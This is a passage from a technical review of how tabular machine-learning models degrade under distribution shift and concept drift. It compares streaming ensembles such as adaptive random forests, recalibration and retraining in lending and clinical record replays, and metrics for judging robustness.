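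After 29 new applicants, the first tree's warning detector reports a change and a background tree starts training. After 35, the drift detector also reports a change, and the background tree replaces the first tree after training on only six applicants. It is still a single leaf, and since most applicants now default, it most likely predicts "defaults" for everyone, which happens to be the best rule after this shift.

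Suppose the other two trees' detectors have not reacted yet. Ten applicants later, the new tree has been right 7 times out of 10, so its vote counts 0.70. The old trees' votes still count 0.82 each, because 45 bad rows have little effect on a record of more than 1,000. For the next applicant from group A, the forest wrongly predicts "repays" by 1.64 to 0.70. Once a new tree with a similar record replaces a second old one, the vote is 1.40 to 0.82 for "defaults". In this example, replacing trees corrects the forest, but the correction is delayed because the old trees' votes still count more.

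The background tree trains on more rows before the drift signal when the change is smaller. If the error rate rose only from 16% to 32%, the warning would come after about 350 rows and the drift signal after about 440, so the tree would have about 90 rows to learn from.

### Testing on each row before training on it

Researchers usually score these ensembles by test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential evaluation. The model predicts each row and is scored on it before training on its label, so every row serves as test data once. A plot of the score over a sliding window shows how far accuracy falls after a drift and how quickly it recovers. Because the model keeps changing, there is no single shift gap to report.

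On many streams, consecutive rows tend to have the same label, so a rule that repeats the last label scores well without using the features. *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* (Assis, Barddal and Enembreck, 2026) reports that this rule had an F1 score of 84.4% on Electricity, a popular stream of Australian price movements, compared with 91.3% for a strong adaptive ensemble. On CoverType, which records forest types, the rule scored 76.4% and an ensemble scored 86.6%. The ensembles clearly learned something on both streams, but much less than their scores alone suggest.

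### Other ways to change the members

Some ensembles add a member and update the weights with each block of data instead of waiting for a detector. The Accuracy Weighted Ensemble (AWE) of 2003 computes a member's weight by subtracting its squared error on the latest block from the error of a model that uses only the label frequencies. On the lender's first full block after the shift, the label-frequency model has an error of 0.218. An old member that predicts default rates of 10% for A and 60% for B has an error of 0.504, so AWE drops it. A new member with the correct rates has an error of 0.216, so AWE keeps it with a weight of only about 0.002.

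The Accuracy Updated Ensemble (AUE) of 2011 weights each member by 1 divided by its squared error and keeps training its best members on new rows. Before any such training, the old member would still have a weight of 2.0, and the new one would have 4.6. Together they would predict a 52% default rate for A, just enough for the right decision.

Dynamic Weighted Majority (DWM), from 2007, adjusts its weights after every row. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes a version that multiplies a member's weight by about 1.1 after a correct prediction and by about 0.9 after a wrong one. A member that is right on only 36 of the next 100 rows keeps 4% of its former weight. Under ARF's formula, the weight of a tree with 840 correct predictions in 1,000 would fall only from 0.84 to 0.80 over the same 100 rows.

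Khan and Sadaoui compared these four ensembles with 11 detectors that each monitor a single model. Each of their six synthetic streams has 40,000 rows and three drifts, which are either abrupt or spread over 1,000 rows. The two real streams are Electricity and a network-traffic dataset for intrusion detection. The table shows ROC AUC with Hoeffding trees as members.

| Stream | One tree with ADWIN | ARF | AUE | AWE | DWM |
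|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Tree, abrupt | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Sine, abrupt | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Mixed, abrupt | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Random Tree, gradual | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Sine, gradual | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Mixed, gradual | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Electricity (real) | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
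| Network intrusion (real) | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

ARF was best on every synthetic stream and AUE on both real ones. On the intrusion data, ARF did worse than a single tree. Khan and Sadaoui conclude that ensembles adapt better than single models with a detector, but their design probably exaggerates the difference. As they describe it, a single model retrains only when its detector finds drift, and then on at most the latest 50 rows, whereas the ensembles keep learning. Fifty rows are too few for a Hoeffding tree to make a useful split, which would explain AUC values near 0.5. The ranking among the ensembles is more informative, although two real streams are too few to establish it.

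### Trees that split when their errors rise

The Hoeffding trees inside ARF check for a split at fixed intervals. LAST (Local Adaptive Streaming Tree) instead puts a change detector in each leaf and splits the leaf when it detects a change. Assis and colleagues found that LAST trees do well alone but make poor ensemble members. At the start of a stream, every member is a single leaf with nearly the same predictions, so the detectors receive nearly the same errors and the trees split at nearly the same time. In an ARF, LAST trees averaged 41 nodes and varied little in size, while ordinary Hoeffding trees averaged 684 and varied widely.

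Their own design, the Hoeffding adaptive splitting tree, keeps the regular checks and adds the detectors. They tested it in five kinds of ensemble, each with 100 trees, on 13 real and 24 synthetic streams, and scored it by F1. On the real streams, the better version beat ordinary Hoeffding trees in 75% of the combinations of stream and ensemble, compared with 38% for LAST. The gains reached 16 points on one stream with ten classes and about 10 points on two others, but were close to zero on streams with two classes, so a lender predicting default would gain little.

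On the synthetic streams, the choice of tree made almost no difference, and all the ensembles recovered soon after each drift. The small differences came from how the ensembles vote and split. In the SEA stream, the label depends on whether the sum of two features is below a threshold. Two of the ensembles had the lowest scores on SEA right after each drift. Assis and colleagues blame trees that kept large vote weights from the previous period, the same delay as in the lender's example. They also say the drift changes which features matter, but by their own description it changes only the threshold, so trees that had learned the old threshold are the more likely cause.

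The combination they recommend uses ARTE, a 2024 ensemble that picks its cut points at random and resets a tree when it detects drift, without first growing a replacement in the background. It gave the most consistent results on the real streams and took less time and memory than ARF. This is some evidence that background trees matter less than ARF's design suggests, though ARTE differs from ARF in other ways too. Random cut points did worst on simulated loan approvals, where the rules have sharp limits, such as approving everyone under 40.

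### Bringing back members for recurring drift

An ensemble that discards old members has to relearn a pattern from scratch when it returns. Earlier methods for recurring drift store trained models and use a statistical test to choose one when the data look familiar. In *Recall or Relearn?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) store labelled rows instead. The members of their ensemble are all the same frozen TabPFN, each given a different set of rows.

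The method cuts the stream into segments wherever it detects a change. It merges a segment with an older set of rows if TabPFN's error on the segment is at most two percentage points higher when predicting from the old rows than from the segment's own. It stores up to 12 sets of up to 1,000 rows each, and also uses three sliding windows of the most recent rows. After each batch of 100 labelled rows, it sets each ensemble member's weight in proportion to e^(−10 × loss), where the loss is the member's log-loss on that batch alone. A member with a loss of 0.3 thus counts about seven times as much as one with 0.5. The method then combines the ensemble's prediction with one from a plain window of the latest 1,000 rows, and shifts weight towards that window if it has done better over roughly the last ten batches.

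The benefit of recall depends on how long relearning would take and how long the pattern lasts. Suppose a pattern returns for 500 rows, or five batches. Once the first batch has been used to identify the pattern, the stored rows give 95% accuracy, while a model that starts afresh reaches 60%, 75%, 85% and 90% over the last four batches. Recall then adds 35, 20, 10 and 5 points, an average of 14 over the five batches. If the pattern lasts 2,000 rows and relearning catches up after the first 500, the average gain is only 3.5 points. In Wu and colleagues' controlled tests, TabPFN needed 50 rows to learn an easy pattern and more than 1,000 for a hard one.

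The table compares accuracy on 29 real streams, 24 controlled streams with returning patterns, and 30 streams from standard generators. All methods received labels one batch late.

| Method | Real | Controlled | Standard generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARF | 73.4% | 67.7% | 88.0% |
| Streaming Random Patches, a relative of ARF that gives each tree a fixed subset of features | 76.6% | 69.5% | 86.4% |
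| TabPFN, latest 1,000 rows | 83.3% | 61.9% | 87.6% |
| TabPFN, rows discarded at each detected drift | 81.5% | 84.1% | 94.8% |
| TabPFN with stored rows (the new method) | 83.8% | 86.4% | 95.0% |

Stored rows helped most on the controlled streams, where removing them lowered the score by 5.6 points, compared with 0.35 points on the real streams. Widening the window to 3,000 rows beat the new method on 21 of the 29 real streams and was about 2.5 times faster, although the new method still had the higher average because it did much better on a few streams with sharp drift. Recalling stored rows therefore helps in the situation it was designed for, but few real streams seem to match that situation. Some of the real streams had also served as development data. On nine segments from two further sources, every TabPFN method and ARF scored between about 98% and 99%, so these segments do little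 to separate the methods.

ARF trailed TabPFN by about 10 points on the real streams. It used only ten trees, against 100 in Assis and colleagues' experiments, so a larger forest might have narrowed the gap. In the CaDrift tests, ARF won where each rule lasted only 500 rows and lost on a longer stream. Which model does better seems to depend on how many labelled rows arrive before the next change.

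### Retraining, alerting or rolling back

ARF never checks whether a new tree is better than the one it replaced, and it cannot restore the old one. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, built these safeguards into a system that wraps around any model. It retrains only if three conditions hold:

- a detector has reported a drift;
- labels have arrived for at least 70% of the planned training rows;
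- the current model's accuracy has dropped by at least five points.

If a drift report fails one of the other conditions, the system alerts a person and keeps the old model. A retrained model first handles 20% of the incoming rows and then all of them, while the old one stays in reserve. The system returns to the old model if the new one does clearly worse or the inputs look corrupted, for example because a sensor is stuck at one value. Corrupted inputs can raise the error rate as concept shift does, but retraining on them fits the model to the fault.

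They tested the system on eight real streams and five with injected changes, using a single Hoeffding tree as the model. The score was the number of correct predictions minus a penalty for each action, with the penalty for retraining measured in wrong predictions. They had hypothesized in advance that the new system would never do meaningfully worse than simpler policies, but the results refuted this. When the penalty for retraining equaled one wrong prediction, either retraining at fixed intervals or retraining at every detected drift had the best or joint-best score on every stream.

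The safeguards helped only when retraining carried a large penalty. On four streams, the system beat both retraining policies and doing nothing when that penalty fell within a certain range. On CoverType, for example, the range was about 146 to 1,706 wrong predictions per retraining. Below the range, frequent retraining was better, and above it, not retraining was better.

The trial period often lowered the score. Removing it, which also removed rollbacks, raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams at the lowest costs, because the system had been rejecting many new models that would have helped. On a stream with subtle corruption, built to show the value of rollbacks, the system did roll back, but simple retraining still made about 25,800 more correct predictions, net of costs, out of some 539,000. The safeguards also take time. When labels arrive 800 rows late, a full cycle of detection, retraining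 and trial takes about 6,400 rows, so the system cannot finish adapting if the data change more often than that.

These results are only indirect evidence about ARF, because replacing one tree out of 100 is a much smaller change than replacing the whole model. They still suggest that ARF loses little by having no trial period when new trees take little compute to train.

### Late labels, false alarms and a small set of streams

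Test-then-train evaluation usually assumes that each label arrives before the next row, but loan outcomes arrive much later. In the lender's example, ARF replaced its first tree 35 applicants after the shift. If the lender makes 100 loans a month and learns each outcome a year later, it will see about 1,200 applicants before the first label from after the shift arrives. The outdated rule is 32 points less accurate than a refitted model would be, so it causes about 380 avoidable errors in that year, compared with about 11 over the first 35 applicants.

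Gomes and colleagues recognised the problem, also tested ARF with delayed labels, and concluded that it remained accurate. ARF also performed fairly well with late labels in the CaDrift tests, but the delay there was only 100 rows, which is short for a lender. An earlier substitute for the outcome, such as a missed first payment, would shorten the wait, although the model would then learn to predict something slightly different. Shorter delays do not help every system. When Sadeghian and colleagues removed the 800-row delay, their system's average score rose on one group of four streams but fell sharply on two streams of insect-sensor readings.

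The detector can also raise false alarms, even with strict settings. Under the lender's covariate shift, the mix of A and B goes from 80/20 to 20/80, and the trees' error rate rises from 16% to 34%. With the same settings as before, ADWIN reports a drift after about 310 applicants, although the old rule is still the best one. The replacement tree has learned from about 60 applicants and is probably still a single leaf, which is right about half the time, compared with 66% for the tree it replaces.

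The damage can be temporary. By the split formula above, the new tree needs a count of about 480 to split on the group column, which takes 80 applicants at six counts each. It would therefore catch up about 20 applicants later if the column is in its random subset. A false alarm does more harm when the rule takes thousands of rows to learn. The forest also limits the harm by replacing trees one at a time.

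Experiments support the view that needless retraining often does little harm. On a stream with one injected abrupt change, a system that retrained at every detected drift did so 17 times before the change, against an average of two for the system with safeguards. The system that retrained more still had the better score when the penalty for retraining was low. Some of its 17 retrainings may have been justified, because the underlying Electricity data drift on their own. The evidence from a stream of poker hands without drift is weaker. Its 379 needless retrainings did not lower accuracy, but the model was right only about half the time, roughly what a constant guess would achieve, so it had little accuracy to lose.

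The most serious weakness of all these comparisons is their data. Electricity appears in all four of the 2026 studies, and CoverType, Airlines and poker hands appear in three of them. Twelve of the 13 streams that Sadeghian and colleagues used come from five datasets, and several of the 29 that Wu and colleagues used are segments of the same long streams. Synthetic streams make up for the shortage of real ones, and their drift dates are known. But their rules are often so simple that every good ensemble learns them quickly, and Khan and Sadaoui's results show that the best method on synthetic streams can do worse than others on real data.

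Researchers have responded by adding harder streams. Assis and colleagues included three streams on which predicting the previous label again does not work, and their new trees gained the most on those. But these benchmarks contain no real stream in which the outcome takes months to arrive, as it does for a loan.

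## Degradation seen in operational records

Banks, hospitals and shops keep records for years, and they often learn an outcome months after the prediction. Researchers can monitor a live system and score its predictions once the outcomes are known, or they can replay an archive, training a model on the early years and testing it on the later ones as if it had been in use. Replays are more common because they need only the archive. All the studies in this section are replays except those of customer churn and of a Siberian university's students, which concern models that an organisation had put into use.

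### Recalibration and retraining

The two standard remedies for a failing model are retraining it on more recent rows and recalibrating it. Recalibration keeps the model and corrects its predicted probabilities with a simple formula fitted to recent outcomes. It usually needs far fewer labelled rows than retraining, because the formula may have only one or two numbers to estimate.

The simplest recalibration adjusts the intercept. It multiplies the odds of every prediction by the same factor, chosen so that the average prediction matches the observed rate. Under label shift, the lender's overall default rate rose from 20% to 50%. The true rates became about 31% in group A and 86% in group B, while the model still predicted 10% and 60%. Multiplying the odds by four raises both predictions to the true rates. Recalibration can also adjust the slope, which spreads the predictions out or pulls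 them together.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It sorts recent cases by predicted risk and fits a non-decreasing step function to the observed default frequencies, so it can't reverse the model's ranking. If the model ranks group B as riskier than group A, but A's default rate rises to 70% while B's stays at 60%, isotonic regression assigns both groups a risk of 68%. The recalibrated model then predicts default for everyone and is right 68% of the time, as often as a retrained model. But because it gives both groups the same score, its ROC AUC is 0.50, against 0.54 after retraining.

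For clinical models, *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends updating the intercept and slope first, then retraining the model partly or fully if needed.

### Three replays of lending records

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared yearly recalibration with yearly retraining on 1.35 million loans issued from 2007 to 2018. They trained XGBoost on loans from before 2010 and tested it on each later year. Recalibration used isotonic regression on the previous year's loans, and retraining used the previous three years' loans. They also tried a selective policy that intervened only when drift measures passed set thresholds. The Brier score in the table is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities.

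| Policy | ROC AUC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.147 |
| Recalibrated every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.145 |
| One retraining and two recalibrations in nine years | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.143 |
| Retrained every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.140 |

Recalibration achieved 87% of retraining's improvement in calibration and 28% of its improvement in the Brier score, but none of its improvement in ranking. It also made the model's quality vary more from year to year, which Rahman and Tabassum attribute to fitting a flexible curve to one year's noise. The selective policy achieved about three-fifths of the ranking improvement with a single retraining, but its thresholds came from the same nine years it was tested on, and a lender would not have had that data in advance.

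The benefit of retraining is probably smaller than the table suggests. The frozen model was trained on only two and a half years of lending, so the retrained models probably had much more data as well as newer data. The replay also treats last year's outcomes as known, although a borrower can default several years into a loan.

A second replay supports the suspicion about data size. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained a boosted ensemble, a random forest and a logistic regression on 134,804 loans that the online lender LendingClub issued in 2013, then tested all three on its 2016 loans. Ranking did not get worse, and the boosted ensemble's ROC AUC was 0.652 on held-out 2013 loans and 0.659 on the 2016 loans. Models trained directly on 2016 loans had a ROC AUC only 0.008 to 0.016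 higher on that year's loans.

The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated on the 2016 loans, with calibration error between 0.071 and 0.081. An intercept adjustment reduced the error to between 0.005 and 0.029, but it relied on the true 2016 default rate, so it was a diagnostic test and not a usable repair. The random forest kept the most error because its probabilities were too extreme, as they had been on the 2013 loans.

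The models' Brier scores rose by between 0.047 and 0.049, but most of this rise was unavoidable. Predicting the true average default rate for every borrower would score 0.132 in 2013 and 0.179 in 2016, a rise of 0.047, because outcomes are harder to predict when the default rate is closer to half. Training on 2016 loans removed only about 0.008 of the models' rise.

Even the higher default rate may not be real, because the data include only loans with a final status. If many 2016 borrowers were still repaying when the records closed, the data would omit them but include those who had already defaulted. Shoeibi and colleagues could not check this, because the data give neither the length of a loan nor the date it ended. Rahman and Tabassum's loans appear to come from the same release, so the same problem may affect their later years.

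Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025), in *PDx*, replayed three sets of loans. Every month or quarter, they retrained four kinds of model, both on all the data so far and on a moving window of recent data. (They call retraining on all the data "fixed origin recalibration".) They then deployed whichever model ranked the newest labelled loans best. The table gives ROC AUC in the first and twelfth periods of use.

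| Loans | Frozen logistic regression | Frozen random forest | Frozen XGBoost | Frozen neural network | Best updated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal loans, LendingClub | 0.667 → 0.637 | 0.653 → 0.609 | 0.697 → 0.679 | 0.648 → 0.648 | 0.697 → 0.701 |
| Small-business loans, US | 0.776 → 0.715 | 0.878 → 0.826 | 0.938 → 0.889 | 0.782 → 0.702 | 0.938 → 0.948 |
| Two-wheeler loans, India | 0.633 → 0.539 | 0.657 → 0.599 | 0.633 → 0.574 | 0.650 → 0.586 | 0.657 → 0.628 |

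Amed and colleagues conclude that linear models and neural networks degrade more than tree ensembles. That holds for XGBoost, which lost 0.042 on average over the three sets, but the random forest lost 0.051, slightly more than the neural network's 0.048.

Updating the models recovered all of the lost performance on the personal and small-business loans. On the two-wheeler loans it recovered about half, and the best updated model's AUC fell as low as 0.588 in the tenth month. (One summary in the paper gives this model an AUC of 0.725 in the twelfth month, but the monthly results and the stated gain of 3.1 points both imply about 0.63.) XGBoost replaced the random forest as the best model on the two-wheeler loans after one month, so a lender that updates only its original type of model could miss some of the gain.

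The absolute scores may be too high because one of the columns that Amed and colleagues mention counts the days up to a borrower's last payment, which a lender can't know when it approves the loan.

### Ranking and calibration in health records

The longest replay covers 19 years (1997 to 2015) of a Brazilian registry, with 67,267 kidney patients and 9.6 million clinical events. In *Beyond Single-Objective Accuracy*, Campos, Rocha and colleagues (2026) reduced each patient's year to a row of event counts, such as dialysis sessions and medicines dispensed, and predicted deaths within the calendar year. They retrained the tree ensembles on the preceding years for every test year from 2007 to 2015. They gave the foundation models rows from the same years, for up to about 3,000 patients who died and 3,000 who survived.

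The table shows results with ten years of training data. The last column is a concordance index over a two-year horizon, the chance that a model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients dies first. Random ranking gives 0.5. The index corrects for patients whose follow-up ended early.

| Model | F1 for deaths, 2007–2015 | F1 for deaths, 2015 | Calibration error | Two-year ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
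| XGBoost | 0.238 | 0.164 | 0.180 | 0.445 |
| LightGBM | 0.247 | 0.178 | 0.177 | 0.425 |
| Random forest | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.089 | 0.377 |
| TabPFN | 0.221 | 0.103 | 0.215 | 0.420 |
| TabICL | 0.222 | 0.109 | 0.263 | 0.542 |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 0.316 | 0.212 | 0.240 | 0.433 |

The best model depended on the measure. Drift-Resilient TabPFN was best at identifying who would die within the year. TabICL was best at ranking patients over two years but had the worst calibration. The random forest had by far the best calibration but, on average, the worst scores on the other measures. Campos and colleagues conclude that robustness is not a single property and that a hospital should check several measures.

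The advice is sensible, but two of the columns are doubtful. Five of the six models rank patients worse than chance over two years. The paper also reports yearly index values for Drift-Resilient TabPFN, which range from 0.511 to 0.628 and average 0.563. That average would put the model ahead of TabICL, so the summary figure of 0.433 can't be right if it measures the same thing as the yearly values.

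Balanced sampling probably caused most of the calibration error. Campos and colleagues trained on equal numbers of patients who died and patients who survived, but between 4.2% and 26% of the test patients died, depending on the year. With a real death rate of 10%, balanced training multiplies the predicted odds by nine, so the model predicts a 50% risk for a patient whose real risk is 10%. An intercept adjustment would remove much of that error. The forest had no clear advantage when the models trained on all earlier years instead of the latest ten. Its calibration error was then 0.203, about the same as the others'.

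Every model in the study was retrained on new data each year, so the results do not show how much performance retraining recovered compared with leaving a model alone. Yearly retraining could not prepare the models for a shift in 2015, when an administrative cut-off shortened the records and the share of patients with a recorded death fell from about 10% to 4.2%. That year, every model's F1 score for deaths was below its average.

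Part of the decline reflects a fall in the share of positive cases. Campos and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, on which a random ranking scores that share. XGBoost fell from 0.198 in the stable years to 0.138 in 2015, but the chance level fell from about 0.10 to 0.04, so XGBoost did no worse relative to chance. In 2012, when changes in billing rules altered how clinics recorded medicines, four of the five standard models did slightly better on this measure than in the stable years, although the paper describes a sudden decline that year in all the models.

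To find out why the models failed in 2015, Campos and colleagues set 11 medication columns to zero in the test rows. All five standard models improved, although *TabFSBench* found that deleting columns normally harms a model. XGBoost's F1 for deaths rose from 0.149 to 0.181 and TabPFN's from 0.141 to 0.201. The models had relied on patterns in medication records that no longer held. Drift-Resilient TabPFN, tested only with the columns zeroed for half of the patients, fell from 0.279 to 0.269, perhaps because it relied more on dialysis records. The starting scores differ from the 2015 scores in the table, and for TabICL the difference is larger than its gain. The direction of the effect, which is the same for all five models, is therefore more reliable than its size.

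In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 predicted which emergency department patients a hospital would admit from 2018 to 2023. The model ranked patients better than it had in the training years, with an average ROC AUC of 0.875 compared with 0.860, but its calibration worsened, and its average daily error in predicting the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Retraining every half-year raised the AUC to 0.893, and retraining every quarter did no better, at 0.892.

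*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compares weekly retraining with no retraining. The model retrained weekly had a Brier score of 0.113 and a calibration error of 0.031, compared with 0.123 and 0.052 for the frozen model. The frozen model also had a calibration intercept of 0.32, which means the real odds of admission were roughly 1.4 times the predicted odds, an error that an intercept adjustment is designed to correct.

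Studies differ on which kind of model keeps its calibration best. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of clinical forecasting, cites one study in which boosted trees lost more calibration than logistic regression in later years and at new hospitals. In a study of British sites, boosted trees stayed calibrated and random forests did not. In a study of heart disease, random forests stayed calibrated over time and XGBoost did not.

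Recalibration can't fix some failures. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* reports on models that predicted which callers would hang up before anyone answered. Models trained before a change in staffing had an AUC between 0.32 and 0.38 on later calls. They tended to rank callers who hung up below callers who stayed, and isotonic regression can't reverse a ranking. Adding columns of operational figures raised CatBoost's AUC to 0.715 and the random forest's to 0.549, and CatBoost trained on calls after the change reached 0.77. Missing information had been part of the problem, as with the English-proficiency column in the census data.

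### Reliance on one feature in supply chains

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* proposes a warning sign that could help companies identify in advance which of their boosted-tree models will fail. Chorok Lee used supply-chain records spanning the start of COVID-19, with eight tasks such as predicting an order's payment terms or shipping point. The models were trained on data from before February 2020 and tested on data from after July 2020.

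Each model produced a set of likely classes for every order, and Lee used conformal prediction to size the sets so that 90% of them would contain the true class. Coverage is the share of sets that do contain it. The loss in this study is the drop in coverage, not accuracy, between the validation period of February to July 2020 and the test period. The warning sign, which a user can compute before deployment, is the share of a model's total SHAP values that belongs to its most important feature.

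| Task | LightGBM, top feature's share | LightGBM, loss (points) | Random forest, top feature's share | Random forest, loss | XGBoost, loss | CatBoost, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 54.2% | 77.1 | 27.9% | 13.8 | 20.4 | −5.3 |
| Shipping condition | 50.7% | 71.6 | 57.4% | 15.8 | 47.2 | 1.1 |
| Shipping point | 48.8% | 18.5 | 52.1% | 22.7 | 80.4 | 61.8 |
| Sales group | 47.3% | 71.2 | 22.5% | 50.0 | 56.8 | 14.5 |
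| Sales office | 42.6% | 0.1 | 24.5% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 28.9% | 11.3 | 17.5% | 2.9 | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| Plant | 23.9% | 10.6 | 26.8% | 15.3 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| Delivery terms, per order | 23.7% | 8.5 | 26.8% | 2.5 | 3.7 | −1.5 |

For LightGBM, ranking the tasks by the top feature's share gave nearly the same order as ranking them by loss (correlation 0.83). For the random forest the correlation was 0.30, which is indistinguishable from chance over eight tasks. Standard drift tests detected a shift in all eight tasks but did not predict which would fail (correlation at most 0.19).

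Lee attributes the difference to boosting, which can reinforce reliance on one feature round after round, whereas the trees of a forest train separately and may favour different features. The table supports this only in part. On four of the eight tasks, the forest relied on its top feature more than LightGBM did. CatBoost, which also uses boosting, had the smallest average loss, at 9.8 points, against 15.4 for the forest, 27.4 for XGBoost and 33.6 for LightGBM. These averages are a weak basis for choosing a model because the LightGBM figures average 50 runs and the others come from single runs.

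The cause of the largest losses is also uncertain. Lee traces two of them to models that relied on the sales document's number, which hardly ever repeats between periods. But document numbers are new in every period, and the loss never exceeded 2 points in a trial run with data from 2018 and 2019. The number of possible classes, which ranged from 13 to 459, was also correlated with larger losses (0.74), and eight tasks are too few to separate the two explanations. Adding eight datasets from other fields gave a correlation of 0.85 for the top feature's share, and the number of classes no longer mattered, but four of those datasets contained no real shift.

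Lee attributes the failures to models that had become confidently wrong. Another explanation fits the shipping-condition task, where accuracy rose by 11.9 points while coverage fell by 71.6. Under the scoring rule Lee describes, a class enters the set only if its probability, added to the probabilities of likelier classes, stays below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.95, a class with a probability of 0.90 enters the set, but if the model later gives it 0.98, the set is empty even if the prediction is correct. Some of the lost coverage may reflect higher confidence, which is a fault of the prediction sets rather than the model.

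Retraining every quarter recovered little of the lost coverage. Coverage improved by 18.9 points for shipping conditions (about a quarter of the loss), 15.5 points for payment terms (about a fifth), and 2.2 points for the sales group. Each figure comes from a single run, and none is statistically significant after correction for testing three tasks.

### Models in use: churn and student success

One of the two cases with a deployed model comes from a large US online shop. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs what went wrong. In September 2013 the shop's researchers built a model to predict churn, defined as making no further purchase within a year of the first. Because the outcome takes a year to observe, the training data ended with customers who first bought in September 2012. In October 2012 the shop launched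 a "buy one, get two free" promotion, whereas earlier discounts had never exceeded 20%. The model therefore scored new customers from October 2013 onwards, but had not been trained on any customers who arrived after the promotion began.

In the later analysis, XGBoost's ROC AUC fell from 0.736 before the promotion to 0.686 after it, and a neural network's fell from 0.729 to 0.676. Both drops are about 0.05, or 7%. The mix of customers had changed, and so had the relationship between one important feature and customers leaving. Before the promotion, customers who received large discounts by email were more likely to leave, but afterwards they were less likely to.

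More frequent retraining would not have prevented this, because when the researchers built the model, no customer who had joined after the promotion had a known outcome yet. Recalibration would not have helped either, both for that reason and because the ranking itself was damaged. The company later moved to continual updates.

The other deployed system is Pythia, which Siberian Federal University introduced in 2023 to warn staff about students likely to fail a course. *Model Drift in Deployed Machine Learning Models for Predicting Learning Success* (Kustitskaya, Esin and Noskov, 2025) examines how the performance of Pythia's models changed over time. One model combines a random forest, XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM, and uses the student's profile, including age, funding, past grades and failed courses. It was trained on 115,635 records of 38,550 students. Another applies XGBoost to the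 first model's prediction and weekly data from the university's online learning platform, such as clicks and current scores.

The profile data and the model built on them were relatively stable, and regular retraining was enough to offset the model's small decline. The platform data drifted moderately, and the models built on them degraded significantly. The best remedy, training a more cautious model and dropping the columns whose contribution to its error had changed, brought no substantial improvement. Click counts depend on how a teacher sets up an online course as well as on how hard a student works, which may be why they drift faster than grades.

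The two models ranked in the opposite order to what their validation scores suggested. The profile model had a weighted F1 of only 0.741, while the platform models found over 99% of at-risk students in cross-validation. The latter figure may be inflated, because the platform data are weekly snapshots with one outcome per student and semester. Unless every fold kept a student's weeks together, the models could have recognised students from the training data.

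In *Evaluation of early student performance prediction given concept drift*, Sonnleitner, Madou and colleagues (2025) replayed student records from the COVID-19 period and found that a linear regression on two hand-made features was more accurate and much less biased than commonly used complex models with many features. They suggest keeping such a model as a fallback for severe drift.

### Few cases, mixed causes and altered outcomes

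Two deployed systems are too few to show how often tabular models fail in use. Kustitskaya and colleagues note that only a few published studies in education describe systems in operation. Many companies could not report a decline, since only 20% actively monitored their models in production, according to a 2021 industry survey cited by Amed and colleagues. Organisations may also be more willing to publish a failure they have repaired, so the published cases may not be typical.

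In most of these records, several things changed at once. The shop's promotion coincided with a year's passing and an influx of new customers. In the kidney registry, shorter records changed both the features and the recorded deaths. COVID-19 was behind the supply-chain losses, much of the emergency-department decline and the change in students' habits, and its second wave weakened the early blood-count model. These studies are therefore not independent evidence of ordinary, gradual drift.

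Decisions based on a model also affect which outcomes people later observe. Lending records, such as those Amed and colleagues used, contain outcomes only for approved applicants. A model can therefore keep rejecting a group that has become safe to lend to, and retraining on the lender's own records will not reveal the change.

Outcomes for students or customers are recorded, but only after the organization's decisions have changed them. Suppose a system like Pythia flags 100 students, of whom 60 would fail without help. The university tutors all 100, and 30 of the 60 pass. Only 30 flagged students now fail, so the share of correct warnings appears to have dropped from 60% to 30%, although the model is as accurate as before. Retraining on these outcomes makes the problem worse because the new model estimates that such students have a 30% risk of failing. If the university then stops tutoring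 them, 60 of every 100 will fail.

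## How to compare robustness fairly

Two studies can test the same models on the same data and disagree about which is most robust, because one measures performance after the shift and the other measures how much performance dropped. Some contradictions between benchmarks come from this choice of measure, and others come from unequal tuning, unequal access to labels or the choice of shifts.

### How the measure decides the winner

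Suppose model A has an accuracy of 0.90 on familiar data and 0.80 after a shift, and model B has 0.78 and 0.76.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 0.90 | 0.78 | A |
| OOD accuracy | 0.80 | 0.76 | A |
| Shift gap | 0.10 | 0.02 | B |
| Growth in the error rate | 100% | 9% | B |
| Effective robustness (explained below) | 0.00 | +0.02 | B |

B has the smaller gap, but A is better on both tests, so a lender that expects a shift like the tested one should choose A. A small gap doesn't by itself make a model good, since a model that guesses at random between two classes has no gap. The robust training methods on TableShift narrowed the gap mostly by scoring lower on familiar data. Loza and colleagues also report a case, though a small one, in which the better-scoring models had the larger gap. The foundation models they class as pretrained on real tables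 had the highest median OOD ROC AUC (0.78, against 0.77 for the synthetic group) and also the largest mean gap (0.019 against 0.012).

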